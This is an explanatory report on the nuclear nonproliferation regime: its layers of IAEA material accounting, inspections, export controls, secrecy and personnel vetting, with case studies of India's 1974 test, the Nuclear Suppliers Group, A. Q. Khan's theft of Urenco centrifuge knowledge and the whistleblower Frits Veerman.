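# Layered safeguards in the nuclear nonproliferation regime: what each layer missed and what caught it

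## What the regime guards and the layers it uses

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections, trade rules and national laws by which governments try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is at its centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Governments and the agency count nuclear material, license exports, keep designs secret, vet staff and visit plants. They expect each of these controls, or layers, to catch some of what the others miss.

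### The material and the two routes to it

A nuclear explosion needs material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. Two such materials matter in practice, plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so obtaining them is the bottleneck in building a bomb. The physics of the chain reaction has been in textbooks for decades, and a state with an arms industry can develop the explosives and electronics with little outside help. Making plutonium or HEU, however, requires large plants and usually takes years. The wartime American bomb project spent most of its money on the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the material, and only a few per cent on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates that a state that already has plutonium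 or HEU metal, and has prepared everything else, could turn the metal into bomb components in seven to ten days.

One route to weapons material is uranium enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are chemically alike, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Plants usually do this with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them.

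Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4% the ratio is 24 to one, so a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the separating work that a bomb requires, and it can do the rest with the same machines.

The other route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. To extract the plutonium, the state must reprocess the spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. Workers behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium chemically. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, this step needs no centrifuges. The route does require a shielded chemical plant and a reactor, which is hard to hide because it gives off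 heat.

### The bargain, and who acts on a breach

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and are entitled to share in its technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

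A member may therefore legally build an enrichment plant if it declares the plant and lets inspectors in. It may also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding charter, sets out the response to a breach. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for supplied equipment back, and the agency's General Conference can suspend a persistent violator from the privileges of membership. The Security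 Council has the power to compel a state, by ordering sanctions or authorising force. Any of its five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed, can veto these measures.

Under the IAEA Statute, reporting noncompliance to the Security Council is close to automatic, but Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, found that practice had drifted a long way from the Statute. Safeguards agreements give the Board discretion where the Statute uses "shall", and they require it to let the accused state offer reassurance first. Governors represent governments with allies and interests, and they tend to ask for more verification before they condemn any state. In two of the eight cases Findlay counted, Romania and Libya, the Board informed the Council "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action.

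Iran's case shows that the steps can be more than a year apart. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report the breach to the Council until 9 September 2026, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and because both can veto Council action, Murphy thought concrete action unlikely. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when a similar report led the Council to order a halt to some of Iran's nuclear work and then to impose sanctions. The Board played the same role both times, but the attitude of the veto-holders had changed.

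### How much material counts

Inspectors cannot chase every gram, so the IAEA works with a threshold, the significant quantity. It is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot exclude that someone could make a bomb. The IAEA glossary gives these values:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (a fissile isotope bred from thorium) | 8 kg |
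| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

For HEU, a significant quantity includes only the mass of the uranium-235. The IAEA estimated that, before the attacks of June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which is the basis for the figure of ten weapons in Murphy's report.

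The significant quantity is a planning number that includes an allowance for the material a state would lose in conversion and machining. People often confuse it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction, which depends on how the material is arranged. A bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium needs roughly 50 kg, twice the significant quantity, but a jacket that reflects neutrons back into the metal sharply reduces that amount, as does compression by explosives.

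The 8 kg value is also more than the minimum needed for a weapon. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and that the US Department of Energy bases its planning on 4 kg. He estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. The 8 kg value thus reflects the agency's budget as well as physics, and a state could in principle divert enough plutonium for a bomb while staying under it.

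### The books and the inspectors

Material accounting is bookkeeping for plutonium and uranium. Plant operators and a national authority do the counting, and the IAEA audits them with its own measurements. Each site is divided into areas. For each area, the operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely exactly zero because scales and chemical assays have errors. At big plutonium plants, those errors can hide a good deal of material. Accounting guards both routes against diversion, the removal of material from a declared civil plant, but it cannot detect material that was never recorded. Some material is lawfully left out of the records, since the model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*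 (1972), exempts uranium in mining and ore processing.

The IAEA checks those books through inspections. Its staff compare records with reports, take samples, and use seals and cameras to keep track of material between visits. The IAEA model agreement limits inspections to avoid burdening industry. A state may object to individual inspectors. It normally gets 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a site that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspection of each reactor is capped at a sixth of a person-year per year, about two months of one inspector's time. Most importantly, routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance, so they have no routine right to enter a neighboring building that concerns them. The agency can seek a special inspection, but it must consult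 the state first, and any dispute goes to the Board.

This left a gap between law and practice. States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, declared or not. (States outside the treaty may have narrower agreements, which apply only to listed plants and materials.) Before 1991, however, the agency treated its task as checking each plant separately. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, describe the working test as whether an inspector could notice in time if one significant quantity of safeguarded material left the facility. The agency verified that a state's declaration was correct but did little to establish that it was complete. The rules on timing widened the gap, since a state did not have to give the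 agency design information on a new plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it.

Iraq exposed the weakness of relying on checks of declared sites. In November 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told parliament that reports on Iraq's declared sites had indicated no significant diversion, but that Iraq had still evaded safeguards in seeking a weapon (Hansard, 1991). The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* says this discovery led the agency's members to reaffirm, between 1991 and 1993, that it must also look for undeclared material. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary extension, gave the agency wider access to do so. By 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had a protocol in force.

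### Goods, designs and people

Export controls help against the secret plant, which accounting misses. Under Article III of the NPT, members may supply nuclear material, and equipment made specially for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons only if the material involved comes under safeguards. National licensing offices and customs services enforce these controls. Two groups of supplier states, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agree on the lists of controlled goods. The IAEA belongs to neither group. The suppliers are strictest about enrichment and reprocessing. Under the guidelines reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), a buyer of that technology should have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, with an approved regional arrangement accepted until the protocol is in place. Export controls can slow both routes, but they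 don't affect parts a state makes for itself, and they work badly against a buyer who lies about the customer or orders a component just below the listed specification.

Restrictions on know-how cover drawings, process data and training. Governments impose them through secrecy laws and limits on what their citizens may teach abroad, and companies through confidentiality rules. They matter most for enrichment, because centrifuges are hard to design from scratch, whereas the basic chemistry of reprocessing has been public since the 1950s. They are also in tension with the treaty's promise to share civil technology. Their major weakness is that copying a drawing, unlike stealing plutonium, doesn't create a shortage that an inventory would reveal.

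Personnel reliability programmes control who gets near the material. Weapons establishments and plant operators check people's backgrounds before granting access, then monitor them through medical and psychological assessments, drug tests and a requirement that colleagues report odd behaviour. Many also forbid anyone to be alone with weapon-usable material. The programmes are meant to stop insiders from stealing material or selling secrets, on either route. They are run nationally, and international inspectors do not audit them as part of safeguards. They also cannot stop a government that has decided to build a bomb, because the staff of its secret weapons plant may pass every check.

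National intelligence is separate from these layers. States collect it for their own purposes, using satellites, intercepted communications and agents, and no treaty obliges them to share what they find. It can cover places that inspectors have no right to visit, and it has often provided the first warning. But the state that holds it decides when and how much to reveal, and other governments can seldom check the evidence themselves.

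### How one layer is meant to back up another

Arland, an imaginary NPT member, has one power station and a stock of declared reactor fuel. Its government secretly decides to acquire 25 kg of uranium-235 in weapon-grade form. Arland could enrich the declared fuel further, but inspectors count that fuel and would notice a missing batch at their next check. So it starts from its own ore instead, in a hidden plant.

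That choice gets Arland past the accountants but exposes it elsewhere. It now needs to run several thousand simple centrifuges for about a year, which requires special steel, vacuum pumps and electrical drives that it cannot make at home. Each order gives a licensing officer abroad a chance to ask who the customer is. Arland also needs a working design, which someone has to steal or sell, and engineers who have run such machines before. A satellite may photograph the plant's hall, power supply and guards, and escaped uranium dust may reveal the plant if inspectors ever get close enough to take samples.

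None of these signs proves much alone. A pump may be for a dairy, and a guarded hall may be used to make artillery shells. The design works only if someone compares the pump order with the photograph, and different governments may well hold the two records.

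## India's 1974 test and the first common export rules

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, beneath the Rajasthan desert near Pokhran. The device used plutonium, and unlike the imaginary Arland, India hid very little until the last stage. Canada had supplied the reactor as development aid, and Canadian and American scientists had been visiting the site for years. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) states that no other country had exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

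### A gift reactor and its plutonium

Canada agreed in April 1956 to give India a copy of its NRX research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to the summary in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design, manufacture and training, and India would provide the site, labour and local materials. The 40-megawatt reactor, CIRUS, began operating in 1960 at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay.

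CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India needed no enrichment plant. Natural uranium sustains a chain reaction only if something slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so CIRUS used heavy water, which absorbs very few because its hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. The United States agreed in 1956 to supply it.

The plutonium's suitability for weapons depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Over time, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can set a bomb off too early. Bomb-makers therefore remove the fuel after a short time, while power companies leave it in to get the most energy from it. The operators of CIRUS changed its core about every six months. US State Department analysts noticed this in 1964, as The Hindu reported from declassified files. They concluded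 that India could start developing weapons if it chose, although they had no evidence that it was doing so.

India separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant on the same site, using chemistry that the United States had declassified in the 1950s. A reactor of this kind makes roughly a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat, so CIRUS could produce at most about 15 kg a year, and less with stoppages. After the test, the US embassy in Ottawa told the State Department (1974) that officials in Canada, which had supplied the reactor, put India's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at 50 to 100 kg, roughly six to twelve significant quantities. The officials admitted that this was closer to a guess than an estimate.

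### Promises without inspectors

In the 1956 agreement, India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", but nobody outside India was responsible for checking. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, attributes this partly to timing, since the two governments made the deal before the IAEA existed.

Canada had another chance in 1960, when it had to settle the terms for supplying fuel. The result was a confidential letter to Prime Minister Nehru, described in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two sides would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from 100 Canadian fuel elements, and the drafters conceded that nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made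 in the Indian elements beside them. The American official who read the letter told a Canadian diplomat that it amounted to no safeguards at all. The Canadian, speaking off the record, largely agreed. He said Canada was too deeply committed to hold out by the time safeguards came up. It feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone with Indian fuel, and that a breakdown would damage Canada's reputation.

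So India audited its own nuclear material. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable from the US embassy in New Delhi, quotes a 1972 judgement by Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses. Export controls had required only India's promise of peaceful use, Canada had trained the staff, and vetting staff could not stop a programme run by the government itself.

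Inspectors did have access to another Canadian-designed reactor, at a power station in Rajasthan. A safeguards agreement between Canada, India and the IAEA came into force in September 1971. But Canadian inspectors privately told the American embassy that the Rajasthan operators had discharged several fuel bundles after a small fraction of the normal time, which suits bomb-making but wastes fuel. The reactor is refueled while it runs, so visiting inspectors had trouble confirming how long each bundle had been in the reactor. The head of Canada's state reactor company publicly denied that any of the test material came from Rajasthan.

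### The "peaceful nuclear explosion"

India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union had already set off nuclear charges to move earth and open up gas fields, and Article V of the NPT promises members a share in the benefits of such explosions. Indian officials had insisted for years that they could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records.

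The suppliers replied that no one can tell the purpose of an explosion from the device. Abraham and Ramana agree that setting off a "peaceful" explosive is technically no different from setting off a weapon. In November 1970 the United States told India in a formal note that it would not regard the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as peaceful. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. India did not accept their interpretation.

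The argument would have failed for an NPT member without nuclear weapons, because the treaty forbids such states to make "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. India had refused to join. IDSA's *NPT@50* recounts that during the negotiations India had asked for progress on disarmament, security for states without the bomb, and safeguards that did not hold back civil nuclear energy. India did belong to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, but that treaty permits underground tests. The test therefore broke no treaty that bound India, and the dispute was about two supply contracts.

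Critics think the contracts were clear enough to rule out the test. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India cheated and has since admitted testing a weapon design. Schneider, writing on the day of the explosion, was milder. He found no deception in the statements of Indian officials, who had said openly that they were studying nuclear explosives. The 1956 wording left room for India's reading, since neither promise mentioned explosions, and a supplier cannot change a contract by sending a note fourteen years later. After 1970, though, India could not claim that the suppliers shared its reading. Washington was in no hurry to raise the issue. An official quoted in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) wanted to ask India whether American heavy water had helped make the plutonium, but only after separate talks about an American-supplied power station had finished.

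### Six years of warnings

Canada had found signs in 1968 that India might be working on a nuclear device. Around 1970 India stopped releasing its plutonium production figures, which prompted Trudeau's warning. Another clue surfaced only after the test, when a senior Canadian engineer recalled overhearing a Trombay researcher and someone from the defence ministry discuss how well fine gold wire conducts electricity. Detonators for implosion bombs use such wire.

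The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that American agencies had more information. In January 1972 State Department analysts warned that India could probably hide its preparations because the United States was making only a modest effort to look. That June a Japanese diplomat told them that India had decided to test and named the Thar Desert as the site, but they discounted this as a personal opinion. In August the agencies jointly rated the chance that India had decided to test as "roughly even". Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations in September. A paper recommending that Washington try to avert or delay a test reached Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, and stayed on his desk.

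Reporting then fell off for 20 months. A scientist representing the US Atomic Energy Commission in India grew suspicious in 1973 because the Trombay laboratory kept refusing him access, but nobody followed up. Satellites had apparently photographed the desert, yet the analysts never asked the photo interpreters to look for a test site. The official post-mortem blamed the low priority policymakers gave to proliferation and each office's assumption that another was searching for evidence. Better intelligence might not have stopped the test. American diplomats thought outside pressure would have no effect on India or would make a test more likely.

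### A list that triggers safeguards

Suppliers already had one common list, drawn up in the early 1970s by a committee of exporters under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger because Article III of the NPT does not spell out which equipment it covers. It was a trigger list, which means that members will sell a listed item only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on it. The list covered equipment but not technology, such as plans and operating know-how. The Zangger Committee's link to the NPT also kept out France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty. American officials warned two months before the Indian test that other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to undercut them, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

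Kissinger, by then also Secretary of State, chose a small secret meeting over a public conference. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in April 1975. France came on condition that the group decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. The members then quarrelled over how far safeguards should reach. Canada, with India in mind, wanted to sell only to states that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards (full-scope safeguards). France would accept safeguards only on exported items and what they produced. It saw the Canadian proposal as imposing the NPT on states that had rejected it. Kissinger would not risk losing France, so the narrower version prevailed.

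The members settled the text in November 1975. In February 1978 the members, by then fifteen, had it published as INFCIRC/254, the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). Before approving the sale of any item on the trigger list, a supplier should obtain the buyer government's formal assurance that it will not be used for any nuclear explosive device, which closes the loophole India had used. The buyer must also guard the items properly and accept IAEA safeguards on them. The same conditions apply if the buyer copies an imported reprocessing, enrichment or heavy-water plant. An imported enrichment plant, or a copy of one, may not enrich uranium above 20% uranium-235 without the supplier's consent. For enrichment and reprocessing sales in general, suppliers are asked only to show "restraint" and to encourage jointly run plants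 in place of national ones.

Under these rules Canada could not have sold CIRUS on the 1956 terms. Inspectors would have counted the fuel, and safeguards would have covered the plutonium when it entered the Trombay reprocessing plant. But India could still have built a second reactor by itself and reprocessed its fuel without inspection, as it did in the 1980s with Dhruva, a larger reactor on the same site. George Vest, the American official who led the talks, had told Kissinger that the guidelines could not prevent home-grown programmes. The guidelines also left out dual-use items, which the group did not list until 1992.

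### Cancelled sales and a lapsed group

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The Press' *Permit cancelled* (1975) reports Gandhi's reply to parliament that Canada had withdrawn an export permit by February 1975. The Soviet Union then supplied fuel and equipment, so the penalty hurt India less than Canada intended.

Washington worried most about sales of reprocessing plants. South Korea gave up a French plant in early 1976 after heavy American pressure. France also agreed to cancel a plant for Pakistan and, by Stewart's account, told the Pakistanis so in March 1977. West Germany kept its contract to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The cancellations resulted mainly from American pressure on individual governments. The guidelines had little direct effect on them because they did not apply to contracts already signed, though the London talks helped to make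 such sales harder to defend. The test also pushed some states towards the NPT. *The Smiling Buddha effect* (2020), titled after the test's nickname, finds that the test energised the treaty's supporters, and Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified within about two years.

After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until 1991. France saw little point in further meetings and feared that developing countries would accuse the suppliers of ganging up on them. The Carter administration had turned to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Stewart argues that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, usually dated to 1975, became a working regime only in the 1990s, and the gap between meetings supports him. Britain detected suspicious Pakistani orders in 1976 and had to approach other suppliers one by one. In 1992, when Iraq's secret programme had been exposed and France was joining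 the NPT, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to any state the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

### The exception for India

The group now has 48 members, who meet yearly and tell each other which export licences they have refused. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. The guidelines are not a treaty, and the group cannot punish a member that breaks them. By 1994 other members were complaining that Russia was supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant despite the new condition. China, which joined in 2004, has kept selling reactors to Pakistan and says that an agreement made before it joined covers them.

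The 1992 condition shut India out of most nuclear trade, since it would not give up its weapons or open all its plants. In September 2008, at the United States' urging, the group exempted India alone. India agreed to separate its civil and military plants, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary halt to testing. The separation plan placed 14 of 22 power reactors under safeguards and committed India to closing CIRUS, which shut down in 2010.

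Supporters said that partial inspection was better than almost none. They argued that India would never disarm in exchange for fuel and had not passed its weapons technology to others. Opponents replied that the group was rewarding the state whose test had led to its creation, and that NPT members who had given up the bomb now got less in return. They also objected that imported fuel for power stations would free Indian uranium for weapons. This objection has some force, because India was short of uranium in 2008. But its two plutonium-production reactors used only a few tens of tonnes a year, against more than 400 for the power stations, so India could have supplied them without imports by putting weapons first. The damage to the rule is harder to dismiss. Pakistan wanted the same treatment, and *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in Pakistan's The News, accuses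 Washington of using heavy pressure to get the waiver.

The exemption lets India buy from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) without making it a member. India and Pakistan both applied for membership in 2016. That June's plenary in Seoul agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*. Both applications were still pending when Hibbs (2024) reviewed them in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* In January 2026 the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) counted the United States, Russia, France and Britain among India's supporters, but admission requires consensus. China remains the main obstacle, according to EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*, even after a 2025 Indian law made it easier for foreign companies to enter the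 country's nuclear market. If India were admitted first, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out.

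## A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs and the control of know-how

In 1975, while supplier governments were meeting in London to agree on a list of controlled equipment, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist in Amsterdam, was learning how to build an enrichment plant. He worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, the company through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed gas centrifuges. That December he left for Pakistan and did not return to his job. Pakistan used his knowledge to make highly enriched uranium for its bombs, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

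### How a centrifuge works and why its design was secret

A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled tube, the rotor, spinning in a vacuum. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently warmed. The spinning pushes molecules containing uranium-238 towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. The difference is slight because the uranium-238 molecules are less than 1% heavier. A slow circulation along the tube increases the separation, so enriched gas collects at one end and depleted gas at the other.

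The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher at the axis than at the wall by a factor of exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molar mass between the two kinds of molecule (0.003 kg per mole), v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the factor is about 1.10 at 400 metres a second and about 1.16 at 500 metres a second.

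Centrifuge designers want the fastest rotor they can get, but its material limits its speed. The stress in a thin spinning tube equals its density times the square of its wall speed, whatever its diameter, so the best materials are strong for their weight. Urenco's early machines had aluminium rotors and its second generation used maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. A rotor 10 cm across with a wall speed of 400 metres a second turns more than 1,200 times a second, and a small flaw in the metal or the bearings can wreck it, so a centrifuge project needed metallurgists.

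The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps the gas through porous barriers and enriches it by less than half a per cent at each stage. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) points out that centrifuges need much less electricity and that a centrifuge plant can grow module by module, whereas diffusion plants are enormous. Those qualities attracted power companies, but they also suit a government that wants to hide a plant.

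Before Khan, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had already carried a centrifuge design out of the Soviet Union in his memory. He worked on centrifuges there as a prisoner, came home in 1956 and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. Britain kept its own centrifuge work secret, and the United States pressed the Dutch and West Germans to do the same. Nonproarchive's *The Khan Affair*, a summary of a British government file, attributes this pressure partly to fear that a foreigner might get hold of the designs. When Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up their partnership in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, named after the Dutch town where Urenco has a plant, they agreed on common security rules. A citizen of any other country could see confidential information only if the partners' joint committee consented.

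### What Khan saw, 1972 to 1975

Khan joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, in May 1972. He had studied metallurgy at Delft and taken a doctorate in Belgium. The Dutch economics ministry, which was responsible for security at the centrifuge project, rated his post as low confidentiality. The domestic security service, the BVD, therefore made only a simple records check and found nothing against him, its minister told a parliamentary committee (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten*, 1979). Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* adds that Khan wrote in a questionnaire that he planned to become a Dutch citizen.

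The British file contains two accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, he was cleared only for "restricted" papers, the lowest grade, but someone gave him secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch cleared him to "secret" without telling the joint committee, and a security officer lost his job over it. In either case, the treaty's own safeguard failed. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told parliament that nobody had asked for the committee's consent (Hansard, 1979).

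Khan learned a good deal from his ordinary work, since FDO was developing ways to manufacture centrifuge parts. When FDO needed reports translated into English, he volunteered his wife as the translator and took the reports home, including some classified as confidential. In the autumn of 1974, Urenco's Dutch partner borrowed him for 16 days at Almelo to translate papers on the more advanced German centrifuges. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes his access there as unsupervised. Other workers saw him walking around the plant with a notebook but did not find it suspicious.

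Nothing in the British file suggests that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1974. India tested its nuclear device that May, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. The work at Almelo followed within weeks. The 1972 check may therefore have been correct at the time, because his motive probably came later. Only continuing checks, such as those personnel reliability programmes are meant to provide, could have detected the change.

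### What the Dutch inquiry could not establish

The Bos working group, made up of Dutch civil servants, investigated the affair in 1979. Parliament received an edited version of its report in February 1980, and the government released the original, *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*, in 2005. The parliamentary committee had objected from the start that officials were looking for other officials' mistakes.

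The investigators could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, they found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. The edited version of their report left out the most awkward point, which concerned the 4-M, then the newest centrifuge design. In the full report, they concluded that Khan could have collected everything FDO knew about centrifuges, possibly including the 4-M. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) treats that possibility as a certainty because the annexes list 4-M tasks that FDO gave him. The list shows that he worked on the 4-M, but it is weaker evidence that he took the design.

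It is also unclear whether Khan took drawings. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister, told the lower house of parliament in January 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints. He believed Khan had mainly reconstructed what he had learned, and had also left with contacts among Urenco's suppliers. Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, traces Pakistan's first centrifuge to Dutch designs and its second to the German machine whose papers Khan had translated. The resemblance is strong evidence that the knowledge came from Urenco, but Khan could have worked from either good notes or stolen drawings.

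By 1975 Khan's curiosity had attracted notice. FDO moved him to a different job after a number of incidents, including suspicious behavior at a nuclear trade fair in Basel that October. The economics ministry's security officer had asked for his removal from centrifuge work. The BVD investigated him a second time but could not establish that he had obtained vital information. Shortly afterwards he went on leave to Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment dates the BVD's interest much earlier, to soon after he was hired, but the British file records no concern before 1975.

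Dutch politicians have given two explanations for why nobody arrested Khan. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, said that prosecutors needed hard evidence of a crime, which began to appear only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, blamed the CIA. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he recalls that the Americans preferred to let Khan go and follow him. Ministers replied that the Dutch intelligence service knew of no such request, though they would not discuss its dealings with the CIA. Lubbers was speaking from memory 30 years later, and no document has surfaced to support him. Donner's explanation is enough to explain why Khan was not arrested in 1975, but it does not excuse what followed.

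The Dutch government did not tell its partners about the theft. Britain asked for a report in April 1979, after the story had reached the press, and in December Lamont said he still had no satisfactory explanation for the delay. The MP Tam Dalyell argued that an earlier warning would have helped British officials understand why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, the electrical drives that power centrifuges. Britain did not require licences for them until November 1978. Governments cannot recover leaked knowledge, but they can tell their export licensing offices what equipment the thief will need to buy.

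A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in November 1983. An appeal court quashed the conviction because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1986 because Pakistan would not extradite him. The criminal file has since disappeared. Archive inspectors think officials probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but nobody recorded the destruction.

### Frits Veerman's warning

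Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO and a friend of Khan's. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house, and Veerman was also offered free trips to Pakistan. The interior ministry's review of his treatment, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), describes what he did next. He telephoned FDO's parent company twice in 1975 without giving his name, and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor, but only in general terms because the supervisor got on well with Khan. That September, after Khan had left, Veerman gave the parent company's managers a detailed account with a BVD official present.

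Khan wrote to Veerman from Pakistan in 1977 asking for photographs of secret equipment. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. By his account, a director told him that the letter would be dangerous for the company if the police got it, and that he had better burn it. Veerman kept the letter. In October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The BVD interviewed him again in 1979, when he handed over Khan's letters.

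In 1986 the national ombudsman found no direct link between the dismissal and what Veerman had told the BVD. In July 2020, seven months before Veerman died, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that his employer, FDO, had probably dismissed him because of his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower.

The ministry's review examined whether the state had also harmed Veerman. He said that the BVD and police had questioned him about 30 times and searched his home. The reviewers found records of three BVD interviews and one with the police, and no sign of a search. They concluded that they could not establish any harmful conduct by the government and that he had no legal claim to compensation, though they praised what he had done. Their evidence was thin because the criminal file was gone, one town had lost its police logs for the relevant decade, and no transcript survived of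 his questioning by a judge in 1983. They also found Veerman's memories inconsistent. The review therefore left his main complaint against the state unproven but did not disprove it.

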